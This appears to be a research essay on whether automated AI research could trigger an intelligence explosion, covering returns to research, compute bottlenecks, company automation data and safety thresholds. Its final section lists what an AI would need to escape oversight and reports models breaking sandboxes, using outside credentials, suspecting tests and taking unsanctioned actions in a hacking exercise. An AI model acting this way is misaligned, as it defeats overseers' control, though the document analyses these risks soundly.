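Software quality rises 512-fold in every row. In the first row, a company achieves this in less than a year and a half, and its progress is speeding up. In the last row, it takes more than six years, and progress is slowing down.

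A λ of 1.40 is hard to believe. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, although extra researchers normally duplicate some of each other's work. Lowering λ to 1 while keeping r at its original value of about 1.39 lengthens the time to a tenfold speed-up from 17 months to 23. So r determines whether progress accelerates, but how fast it accelerates also depends on λ.

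The example may also start too slowly. It begins at today's pace, but automation could suddenly give a company far more researchers than it has now. If that doubled the pace on the first day, every period in the table would be half as long.

### What past research suggests about r

When research effort and software quality both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of quality divided by the growth rate of effort. If effort doubles once a year and quality doubles three times in two years, r is 1.5. Researchers can estimate r from historical data on AI if they can measure both.

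Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, measured research effort by the number of published papers. Their central estimate of r was 1.89 for language models (90% interval 1.07 to 3.21) and 1.26 for computer vision (0.73 to 2.09). For reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error, the interval was 0.38 to 2.71. Only the language-model interval lies entirely above 1.

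Counting papers misses a lot of relevant research done outside the counted group. For example, the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, uses a technique inspired by computer vision research, and AI companies borrow ideas from universities. If effort outside the counted group grew more slowly than effort inside it, the true r is higher than these estimates. Ho and Whitfill also had only one average rate of software progress for each field, so they had to assume that the rate was constant.

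A second measure uses OpenAI's staff and spending on computing power after late 2022. Each year, staff numbers grew about 2.3-fold and spending on computing power about 3.7-fold, while training efficiency across the industry rose about threefold. If computing power makes up two-thirds of research spending, r is just below 1. That is too low for progress to accelerate, whereas the first measure implied that it would.

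Both measures come from years in which companies were rapidly adding chips, and some gains that look like better software may have depended on the extra hardware. The Transformer, for example, gives a large advantage in big training runs but a fairly small one in small runs. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers might not have found such improvements or benefited much from them, and r would have been lower. The estimates could also be too low, because most leave out improvements in post-training and scaffolding. They also count how many researchers AI could replace without considering how good those researchers are, and even a very large number of mediocre researchers may be unable to do the work of a brilliant one.

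Another problem is that most estimates measure how efficiently AI is trained, while the size of an automated workforce depends on how much computing power it takes to run AI. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) therefore estimated r mainly from how quickly the computing power needed to reach a fixed score on a science test had fallen. The estimate was 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. At 1.07, each doubling of total research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the doubling needed to sustain the process. This method measures the workforce better, but it relies on few models over a short period, so Tadepalli also used training estimates.

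An r above 1 is therefore plausible, but the evidence doesn't establish it. Even a precise estimate from past data would leave room for doubt, because economists tested the model on economies in which research and productivity grew by a few per cent a year, whereas an intelligence explosion would increase research labour by orders of magnitude within a few years.

### How long each round takes

In Chan and colleagues' example, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many of them would fit into about 19 months. The first nine take 17 months, and all the others take two. Mathematicians call that 19-month point a singularity. Nobody expects software to become infinitely good, and a singularity in a model of a real process usually means that something is missing from the model.

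Ord thinks the standard equation leaves out the time it takes to put an improvement to use. The equation treats progress as continuous, as if each small gain immediately helped to produce the next. In practice, someone has to build the better system before it can do any research. Ord calls the length of each round of improvement the "generation time", a term also used for chain reactions like the one in Fermi's reactor.

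Suppose the first round of AI research takes one year, the second half a year, the third a quarter, and so on. Infinitely many rounds would fit into two years. If the rounds instead take one year, a half, a third, a quarter, and so on, each is still shorter than the last, but their total length grows without limit. Only a finite number of rounds can finish by any given date, so if each produces a finite gain, the total gain by that date is also finite.

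Ord's theorem follows from this. Growth can reach infinity in finite time only if all the rounds together take a finite amount of time and produce an infinite total gain. Larger gains per round can't make up for rounds that shorten too slowly. The gains can shrink from round to round, as long as their sum grows without limit.

A large training run can take three months or more, so this constraint would matter early in Chan and colleagues' example. From the third doubling onwards, each doubling takes less than three months. By the ninth, software quality is doubling about six times in the time one such run takes.

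If the AI workforce in the example improves only once every three months, when a new model finishes training, and everything else stays the same, software takes about two and a half years to become 512 times as good, instead of 17 months. Progress never becomes infinitely fast, but software quality still rises more than fivefold in the tenth three-month round alone. Long training runs would therefore give people more time near the start of an explosion but wouldn't necessarily stop it.

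Companies might also shorten training runs. Forethought argues that better algorithms have made training and experiments more efficient and could keep speeding them up. A 512-fold gain in efficiency would in principle cut a three-month run to about four hours. In practice, a company would have to divide the gain between speed and quality, because using all of it for speed would produce a model no better than the old one, and using all of it for quality would leave the run at three months.

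A round that only rewrites an AI's scaffolding can take seconds, but Ord expects such gains to run out soon if the underlying model stays the same. At the other extreme, designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. Ord therefore considers it very unlikely that generation times could come arbitrarily close to zero.

Ord finds it plausible that progress would speed up as AI took over the research, then settle into fast but steady exponential growth once the rounds of research could get no shorter, and eventually level off. This is less extreme than the standard model, but people might still lose oversight. If AI made research ten times faster and the pace then held steady, each year would still bring what used to be a decade of progress.

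### Whether labour can replace computing power

AI researchers test their ideas by running experiments on chips. In a software-driven intelligence explosion, the amount of research labour grows rapidly while the stock of chips stays roughly constant. More careful thought might make up for the lack of extra experiments, since a good researcher can learn more from a few well-chosen tests than a careless one can from many. But if researchers can't tell whether an idea works without a test that uses a lot of computing power, millions of them could end up waiting for the same chips.

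*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines whether labour and computing power can replace each other in AI research, using spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. If companies responded by buying far more computing power per employee, that would suggest the two are interchangeable to some degree. Economists measure this response with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, labour can substitute for computing power, and an intelligence explosion remains possible with a fixed stock of chips. If it is below 1, the shortage of chips eventually holds research back, however much labour there is.

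Measured by raw computing power, the elasticity was 2.58. At that value, a company uses about six times as much computing power per employee when the price of computing power relative to wages halves.

Whitfill and Wu then measured computing power by how many experiments it could support at the size of the company's largest models. This time the elasticity was about −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that additional researchers don't help without additional experiments.

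The same purchases can support both results. Imagine that the price of computing power halves and a company buys six times as much for each researcher. It seems to have shifted heavily from labour to chips. But if its largest models also take six times as much computing power to train, each researcher can run only as many full-size experiments as before. Each experiment now costs three times as much, since it uses six times the computing power at half the price. The company has kept the same number of experiments per researcher even though their price has tripled, which suggests that it can't replace them with more labour.

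So the disagreement is about how large an experiment has to be, and the data can't settle it. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing power, so they assumed that every company used a third as much for research as for training in every year. This fixes the number of full-size experiments in advance, and they acknowledge that it could make their second estimate badly wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that is hard to reconcile with this assumption, that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024 went into final training runs. The higher elasticity is fragile too, because it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold, when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing power differently.

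Researchers can already predict some properties of large models from small ones. If a test at a thousandth of full size is just as informative, a company can run a thousand times as many. This alone wouldn't remove the bottleneck, because the number of tests would still be fixed. To remove it, AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small tests. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* describes research that makes this look difficult, since the algorithms that helped most in large models also took the most computing power to find and check.

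In a middle case, extra labour always helps, but less than it would if the number of chips grew too. Ho and Whitfill calculate that r would then fall to about a third of its estimated value, because only about a third of research spending goes on people. Their estimate for language models would drop from 1.89 to 0.63, and all their central estimates would be below 1. Under this assumption, automating AI research would still speed it up, but the acceleration wouldn't sustain itself.

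Even if computing power sets a hard limit on the pace of AI research, progress could still speed up greatly for a time. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines a standard formula in which labour and computing power are only moderately bad substitutes. Under this formula, adding an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers today would make software progress about thirty times as fast. More labour could not raise the pace further, and the pace would fall as ideas became harder to find. Even a few months at thirty times today's pace could bring years of progress.

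### How many researchers can work at once

In the standard model, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there already are, so there is no upper limit on useful labour. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that this can't be right, because a factory with twice the workers and machines can make twice as many of the same product, but two research teams that make the same discovery have made only one.

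Some steps in AI research have to happen in order. For example, each stage of a training run starts from the result of the previous stage. More chips let a company run more experiments at the same time, but shortening a long sequence of calculations takes faster chips or better methods.

Organising AI researchers is a separate difficulty. Copies of one model can read each other's experiment logs without months of training, but they also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers could eventually build teams of AI systems whose thinking varies more than people's does, though current systems are much more alike.

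Trammell therefore adds to the model the technology for organising research, such as software that coordinates a team of agents. If this technology improves at least as quickly as the workforce grows, the standard result still holds. If it lags behind the workforce but improves faster than the AI software, the explosion still happens, but more slowly. If it improves just fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may make progress permanently faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

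This means that in Trammell's model, an r above 1 in the historical estimates no longer guarantees an explosion on fixed inputs, though an r below 1 still rules one out. Past research provides little evidence about the limit, because human research teams have usually been too small to reach it.

### Tasks and data that resist automation

Tadepalli shows that an explosion can start before AI can do all of the research, provided that people's share of the work keeps shrinking fast enough. Research can go only as fast as people finish their share, so if that share falls from 10% to 5% and then to 2.5%, the limit on speed doubles each time.

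Tadepalli's model has two conditions for an explosion. AI has to take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough, and it has to become cheaper to run quickly enough. AI has to meet both, however far it exceeds one of them. If it takes over more tasks without becoming cheaper to run, a company has to spread the same number of AI workers over more tasks.

The figure for the efficiency condition is the r of 1.07 given above. The comparable figure for the spread of automation, which must also exceed 1, is 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22. Tadepalli based it on METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In the central estimate, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the research work that people still do.

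That figure depends on the assumption that only length makes a task hard. Some short tasks may take longer to automate, such as choosing which of two ideas should get a month of computing power, so automation could be spreading more slowly than the figure suggests. Both conditions held in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, but Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. The model also leaves out the computing power needed for training and experiments, so it can't show whether a shortage of chips would stop the process.

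Cunningham and colleagues expect uneven automation to produce growth spurts. A company in the middle of one might think an explosion had begun. But suppose building a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces that process to almost nothing, the total can't fall below 50 units. Some improvements also have a low ceiling. For example, if code already uses a chip at half its maximum efficiency, nobody can make it more than twice as fast.

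Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that, after 2028, the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress. Models can instead learn from their own successful attempts at problems whose answers a computer can check, but biology has fewer such problems than programming.

AI research is fairly well suited to this method, because an agent can change a training program and measure whether the resulting model improves. Cunningham and colleagues therefore consider a narrow acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at improving algorithms but not at most other economically valuable work. The feedback loop needs only the ability to improve algorithms. Hacking is also easy to check, because an attempt to enter a computer usually either works or fails, so a narrow acceleration could still threaten oversight.

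### Measurements that would decide

The most useful missing number is how quickly AI becomes cheaper to run at a given level of performance. Tadepalli calculates that knowing it exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24%. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of this rate differ by a factor of about ten, and AI companies could narrow the range by releasing their own figures.

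Companies could also publish how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on spending to run AI researchers. Without it, outsiders can't properly measure the growth in research effort, which is half of the calculation of r.

Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they improve an algorithm. This would help show what researchers can do with a fixed supply of chips, which better records of past spending would not. They also suggest testing whether algorithms that work in small models keep working in larger ones. If small budgets produced nearly as many useful improvements as large ones, Whitfill and Wu's more optimistic figure would look much more credible. The largest tests would have to take place inside AI companies, because few others could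 afford them.

Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem and a fixed amount of time. A suitable problem might be training a small language model more efficiently. The results would show how many agents can work together before the extra ones mostly repeat each other's work, and whether better coordination software raises that number.

Ord recommends requiring companies to report how long each round of pre-training and post-training takes. This would show whether the rounds were getting shorter as the systems improved.

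Cunningham and colleagues combine several of these quantities into one test. They measure AI's ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale based on many benchmarks. They calculate that acceleration becomes self-sustaining when a one-point rise on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual gain per point, based on how much engineers say AI helps them, is about 9% since coding agents arrived, and they see signs that the gain has been increasing.

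Passing 15% would be strong evidence of acceleration at that moment, but not of how long it could last. Ord points out that we can't tell from growth over a limited period whether a process will explode, since a bottleneck may appear later or an existing one may disappear. If monthly growth rose from 10% to 20% and then to 30%, that would fit an explosion, a temporary spurt, or a climb towards a faster but steady pace. Knowing the lengths of successive training rounds would help to tell these apart, which is a good reason to collect them before the growth rate starts to rise.

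## How much of AI research is automated and whether progress is accelerating

AI does a large and growing share of the work at AI companies, but that alone doesn't show that AI is improving faster. Some measures test what AI can do on set tasks, others record how heavily companies use it, and only a few track the pace of progress. The three kinds of measure give different impressions, partly because outsiders rarely see the data needed to measure the pace.

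### How long a task AI can complete

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of what AI can do. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that time horizons on mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. The best figure in March 2025 was about an hour.

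To estimate a time horizon, METR first works out how long each task takes skilled people, by timing some of them or by making an estimate. It then has a model attempt the tasks, and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task. The time horizon is the length at which the curve passes 50%. The standard method assumes that the odds of success fall by the same factor each time the length doubles. For an invented model whose odds halve with each doubling, the curve looks like this:

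| Time the task takes a person | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| 2 hours | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 32 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

This model has a time horizon of eight hours, measured by how long the tasks take a person. The model itself may finish an eight-hour task in twenty minutes. It would fail half of these tasks, so a company couldn't leave it alone with a day's work. A company that needed it to succeed four times out of five would have to stick to two-hour tasks.

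The method is least reliable for long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) used 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. The report put Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 5 hours 20 minutes, but the data were compatible with anything from about 3 to 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours for the next model, Opus 4.6, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 could do so many of the tasks that METR had few failures on which to base an estimate.

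METR has since added longer tasks, but they are expensive to make. Timing two experts on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work. The tasks also go out of date quickly. At the November rate of growth, a 27-hour horizon would reach about 270 hours (nearly seven working weeks) within a year.

The doubling time of METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people and found that this changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours.

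But the doubling time depends on which tasks and years are included. In January, METR estimated about seven months since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024. With its older set of tasks, the 2023 and 2024 figures were 165 and 109 days. The 3.6 months in the November report is about 110 days, so it confirms that growth is fast but doesn't show that it sped up during 2026.

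Doublings of the time horizon may not all be equally hard either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If so, some of the earlier growth was less impressive than it looks, and a doubling now is a larger improvement than a doubling in 2024.

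### Work that needs judgement

On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people it tested. They do worse on tasks that can't be scored automatically. METR asked models to design new tests of AI for its researchers, but its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also graded philosophical arguments less well than people did, though Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks.

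Epoch AI tested six models, including the two that lead its capability index, on real work from its own office. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

Some evidence points the other way. Chan and colleagues cite work in which AI predicted better than experts which research ideas would succeed, at least in some situations, and a case in which AI systems working alone found better solutions to a safety research problem than people had. Choosing between existing ideas may be easier for AI than coming up with a good one, which would explain why it can judge ideas well and still design useless tests.

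### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, according to the company's June post *When AI builds itself*. In September, Anthropic published a more informative figure, which Chan and colleagues cite. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. This figure counts whole pieces of work, so just writing the code for a researcher's idea doesn't qualify.

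*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes one extrapolation of this steep rise, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and does nearly all of it by the end of that year. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) The extrapolation assumes that the remaining three-quarters of the work is about as easy to hand over to AI as the first quarter. A company would normally hand over the easiest work first, so the rise could well slow.

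OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research staff were running agents for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that a person worked. Before June, agents had run for less time in total than people worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth by usage used more than $7,000. These figures measure effort, not results, since eight hours an agent spends on a dead end count as much as eight hours spent fixing a serious bug.

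OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work. Use of agents grew in every category between January and August, and they did noticeably more technical troubleshooting and monitoring of training runs. One team stopped holding help sessions for researchers with broken experiments after attendance fell. High-level planning remained a tiny part of the agents' work.

Among tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of those that agents completed successfully still needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If those tasks failed more often than the rest, its success rates are too high.

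In a November update, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex tasks on inference code, the software that runs a finished model. A company that handed its training-run checks to agents would still need engineers for complex work on inference code.

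These results look modest next to METR's 27 hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google with the length predicted from benchmark scores. The prediction was 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google. Between June and October, OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly than the benchmarks implied. Part of this gap may come from Naam's conversion of scores on a general capability index into time horizons, but part is probably real. METR has to specify a task well enough to score it, while a researcher may ask an agent to "find out why the loss went up", which requires knowing what the team recently changed. A 27-hour horizon is therefore a poor guide to how much work a researcher can safely hand over.

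### Why a lot more code can mean slightly faster research

Suppose a research project takes 100 days. Researchers spend 25 days writing code, 30 on other work such as choosing and interpreting experiments, and 45 waiting for experiments to run.

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, including 25 days of coding, and AI can write 80% of the code in almost no time. The researchers write the rest in 5 days and spend another 5 checking the AI's code, so coding takes 10 days instead of 25. The project then takes 85 days, and research is about 1.2 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the project would still take 75 days, and research would be only a third faster.

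Doubling the pace of this 100-day project would mean finishing in 50 days. The experiments take 45 of those days, so the 55 days of human work would have to shrink to 5. AI would have to speed up all of that work elevenfold, including choosing experiments and interpreting results.

This kind of calculation underlies a disagreement between Anthropic and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times the one it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets that as speeding up staff about fortyfold, and guesses that about fivefold would be enough. Either figure could be right, depending on the project. In the 100-day example, a fivefold speedup is enough if human work takes 62.5 of the days, but a fortyfold speedup is necessary if it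 takes a little over 51. A difference of eleven days of human work therefore changes the required speedup by a factor of eight, and nobody has published good figures on how much of the time in AI companies' projects is human work.

The example is stricter than real life, because researchers work on other projects while they wait and can reduce the waiting by choosing experiments better. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, uses the code figures to argue that the bottleneck can't be very strict. If coding took half of a researcher's time and code was useless without the other half of the work, instant coding could only double the amount of code worth writing, but Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much. Kwa concludes that, under every model he tried, coding agents have more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic gets done.

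That conclusion depends on each line of code being as good and as concise as before. AI tends to make code so easy to produce that people ask for things they would once have skipped, such as an unnecessary chart, so the amount of code rises faster than its value. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions. His figure is also for one researcher's output, and in the example above, doubling the speed of all human work would shorten the project only from 100 days to 72.5.

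### Whether progress itself has sped up

The best outside evidence on the pace of progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, METR staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data, including scores for unreleased models. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

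METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace doubled and that share applies to the increase, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level.

The estimate is less certain than the interval suggests. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR analysed the data in other ways, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. METR says this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's older scores understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic's models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals.

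Readers also can't check the strongest evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. This is one of the assessment's most important claims, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. The unreleased models also matter because, Mowshowitz writes, the scores of public models alone could reflect a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived, with no change in the pace before or after.

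I trust the finding that progress sped up more than I trust the 80% figure. Progress has sped up before without much help from AI. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast in the two years from April 2024 as in the two years before. That change roughly coincided with the first reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning. Nine months after the change began, AI was still writing only a few per cent of Anthropic's code. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration, but a good new training method could look much the same in the data as help from AI.

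The acceleration may also be narrower than an index suggests. In another analysis, Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures that mostly cover programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment.

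The 88% can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 26%, because one counts code changes and the other counts research and development work. A person who corrects a single line has contributed to a code change but might still count as giving only high-level supervision. But the two companies seem to differ in whether they see any acceleration, which could reflect a real difference in how they use AI or a difference between their indexes.

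In late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, sounded more impressed. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. An executive's remark is weaker evidence than an index, and a company that has just released several models has a reason to make its methods sound powerful. Still, the two statements don't necessarily conflict. If ideas are getting harder to find, progress would have slowed without AI, and a steady rate could mean that AI is offsetting that slowdown.

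### How near the feedback loop is to sustaining itself

A one-time doubling in the pace of AI progress would not mean that the pace will keep rising. In July 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research about 9% more productive. They think each point would have to add 15% for the acceleration to sustain itself.

Because the gains compound, a ten-point rise makes research about 2.4 times as productive at 9% per point and about 4 times as productive at 15%. At 9%, AI would help a great deal, but a company would still have to add chips and staff to keep up its pace.

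Chan and colleagues read this work as showing that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold. It's hard to say how close they are, because the 9% rests on engineers' own estimates. METR (2026) found that a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions. METR's earlier research also showed that people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up.

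The November assessment of Anthropic helps answer part of this question. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) now thinks the step in the feedback loop from better AI to more research labour is much stronger than he previously believed, because a moderate rise in scores brought a large increase in useful labour. He also expects full automation of AI research sooner than he did before.

Davidson changed his mind less about whether an intelligence explosion would follow. If Anthropic's pace has doubled mainly because of extra labour, a shortage of computing power can't be the immediate obstacle that some economists had argued it would be. But it could become an obstacle later, which Davidson always considered the more plausible version of the argument. Some of the best algorithms may also still depend on larger training runs.

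### The speeds at which companies would sound the alarm

Anthropic and OpenAI have both named a speed of progress that would call for stronger precautions. Anthropic's safety framework has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which the company assesses by asking whether AI has doubled the pace of progress. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets its highest level for self-improvement at five times the 2024 pace, sustained for several months. At that pace, for example, an advance like the one from OpenAI's o1 model to o3 would take about four weeks. A superhuman AI research scientist would also meet this level, even if no one had yet measured a speed-up.

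If research ran at twice its old pace, Anthropic would be at its threshold. OpenAI would be well short of its own, because an advance that used to take twenty weeks would still take ten. OpenAI's speed test would also be met late, because by the time research had run at five times the old pace for three months, the company would have made what used to be fifteen months' worth of progress.

Anthropic's lower threshold should give more warning, but only if someone can tell when the company crosses it. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the speed-up at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, with a central estimate slightly under twofold. Anthropic suspected that this estimate was too high, but also considered a speed-up of more than twofold plausible. METR calculated a 1.97-fold speed-up from one of the company's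 main indicators.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in November that Anthropic seemed to have passed the mark for dramatic acceleration. The plausible range for the acceleration is 1.3 to 3, so the available measurements can't show whether Anthropic is above or below 2. Requiring the company to treat the threshold as crossed unless it could show otherwise would avoid that problem.

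Crossing a threshold matters only if the company slows the research in response. OpenAI's experience in August suggests that slowing research takes more than restricting one model. After early signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI confined it to more secure research environments. Within a week, researchers cut the computing power they gave to Astra-class models in one set of training work by 59%. They moved about 85% of the freed computing power to other models, so the total hardly changed.

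## What a system would need to leave oversight and stay out of reach

Faster research would bring a capable system sooner, but an AI can be a very good researcher and still be unable to escape. To leave oversight and stay out of reach, a system would normally need:

- the inclination to try;
- skill at finding and using security flaws;
- the ability to run on machines its developer doesn't control;
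- money and computing power;
- the ability to work for long periods without help;
- the ability to remain in operation once people respond.

Some of these requirements don't always apply. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model elsewhere, so it has no security to get past. A person who sympathised with a system could pay its bills.

### Why a chain is harder than any one link

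If a system had a 70% chance of meeting each of the six requirements, and those chances were independent, it would have about a 12% chance (0.7<sup>6</sup>) of meeting all of them. A high score on one ability is therefore weak evidence that a system could escape.

The chances probably aren't independent, because the same general ability helps a system hack, run servers and make money. Suppose half of all systems are strong, with a 95% chance of meeting each requirement, and half are weak, with a 45% chance. The average chance per requirement is still 70%, but the chance of meeting all six is now 37% for a developer who doesn't know which kind of system it has. Nearly all of that risk comes from the strong systems.

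A system might also get more than one attempt:

| | One attempt | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Independent requirements | 12% | 71% |
| Half of systems strong, half weak | 37% | 54% |

Repetition helps less in the second row because trying again doesn't make a weak system more capable. Ten attempts give it only an 8% chance of success, while a strong system is almost certain to succeed.

The figures for ten attempts assume that nobody learns from a failure. A developer who notices the first attempt can close the gap the system tried to use and withdraw the system before it tries again.

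### Inclination can fall while skill rises

Anthropic tests whether its models are inclined to break out by giving them tasks in sandboxes it has deliberately weakened. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, released five months earlier. Mythos 5.2 is also better at hacking, so the inclination to break out can fall sharply from one model to the next while the skill to do so rises.

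Models that misbehave less often may still leave their sandbox. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an Anthropic test in which something outside the sandbox would help the model finish a routine task. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but once they had, they misbehaved far less often than earlier models. Simple measures, such as describing the sandbox's rules to the model or giving it a way to report a hole in the sandbox, cut how often models reached outside by up to 96%. A cut that large would reduce a rate of one in three to about one in 75.

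Most of this behaviour looks like an attempt to finish the job. In its September system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says the misbehaviour it found through monitoring occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs and was aimed at completing the user's task. A system that breaks out to complete a task has no obvious reason to hide afterwards or rent a server. But 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* argues that training rewards models for solving problems aggressively, by whatever means they can find, and that this could give them a motive to seize more computing power.

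The test results may also make the newest models look safer than they are. According to Pogorelec, Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of a test more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and without the model's usual safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

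The number of attempts also depends on how much people use a model. The rate per task fell about thirteenfold between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2, but the total would stay about the same if a company gave the newer model thirteen times as many tasks. A model that tried to escape once in 100,000 tasks would make ten attempts a day at a company running a million tasks a day.

OpenAI is also trying to make models better at hacking without making them more inclined to overstep their limits. In November, its *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a model that the company had trained both to find exploitable flaws and to stay within the limits that security researchers set. If such training works, companies can sell very capable hacking models that rarely overstep. The models' safety would then depend heavily on that training, because they would already have the skill to overstep.

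### Finding flaws and using them

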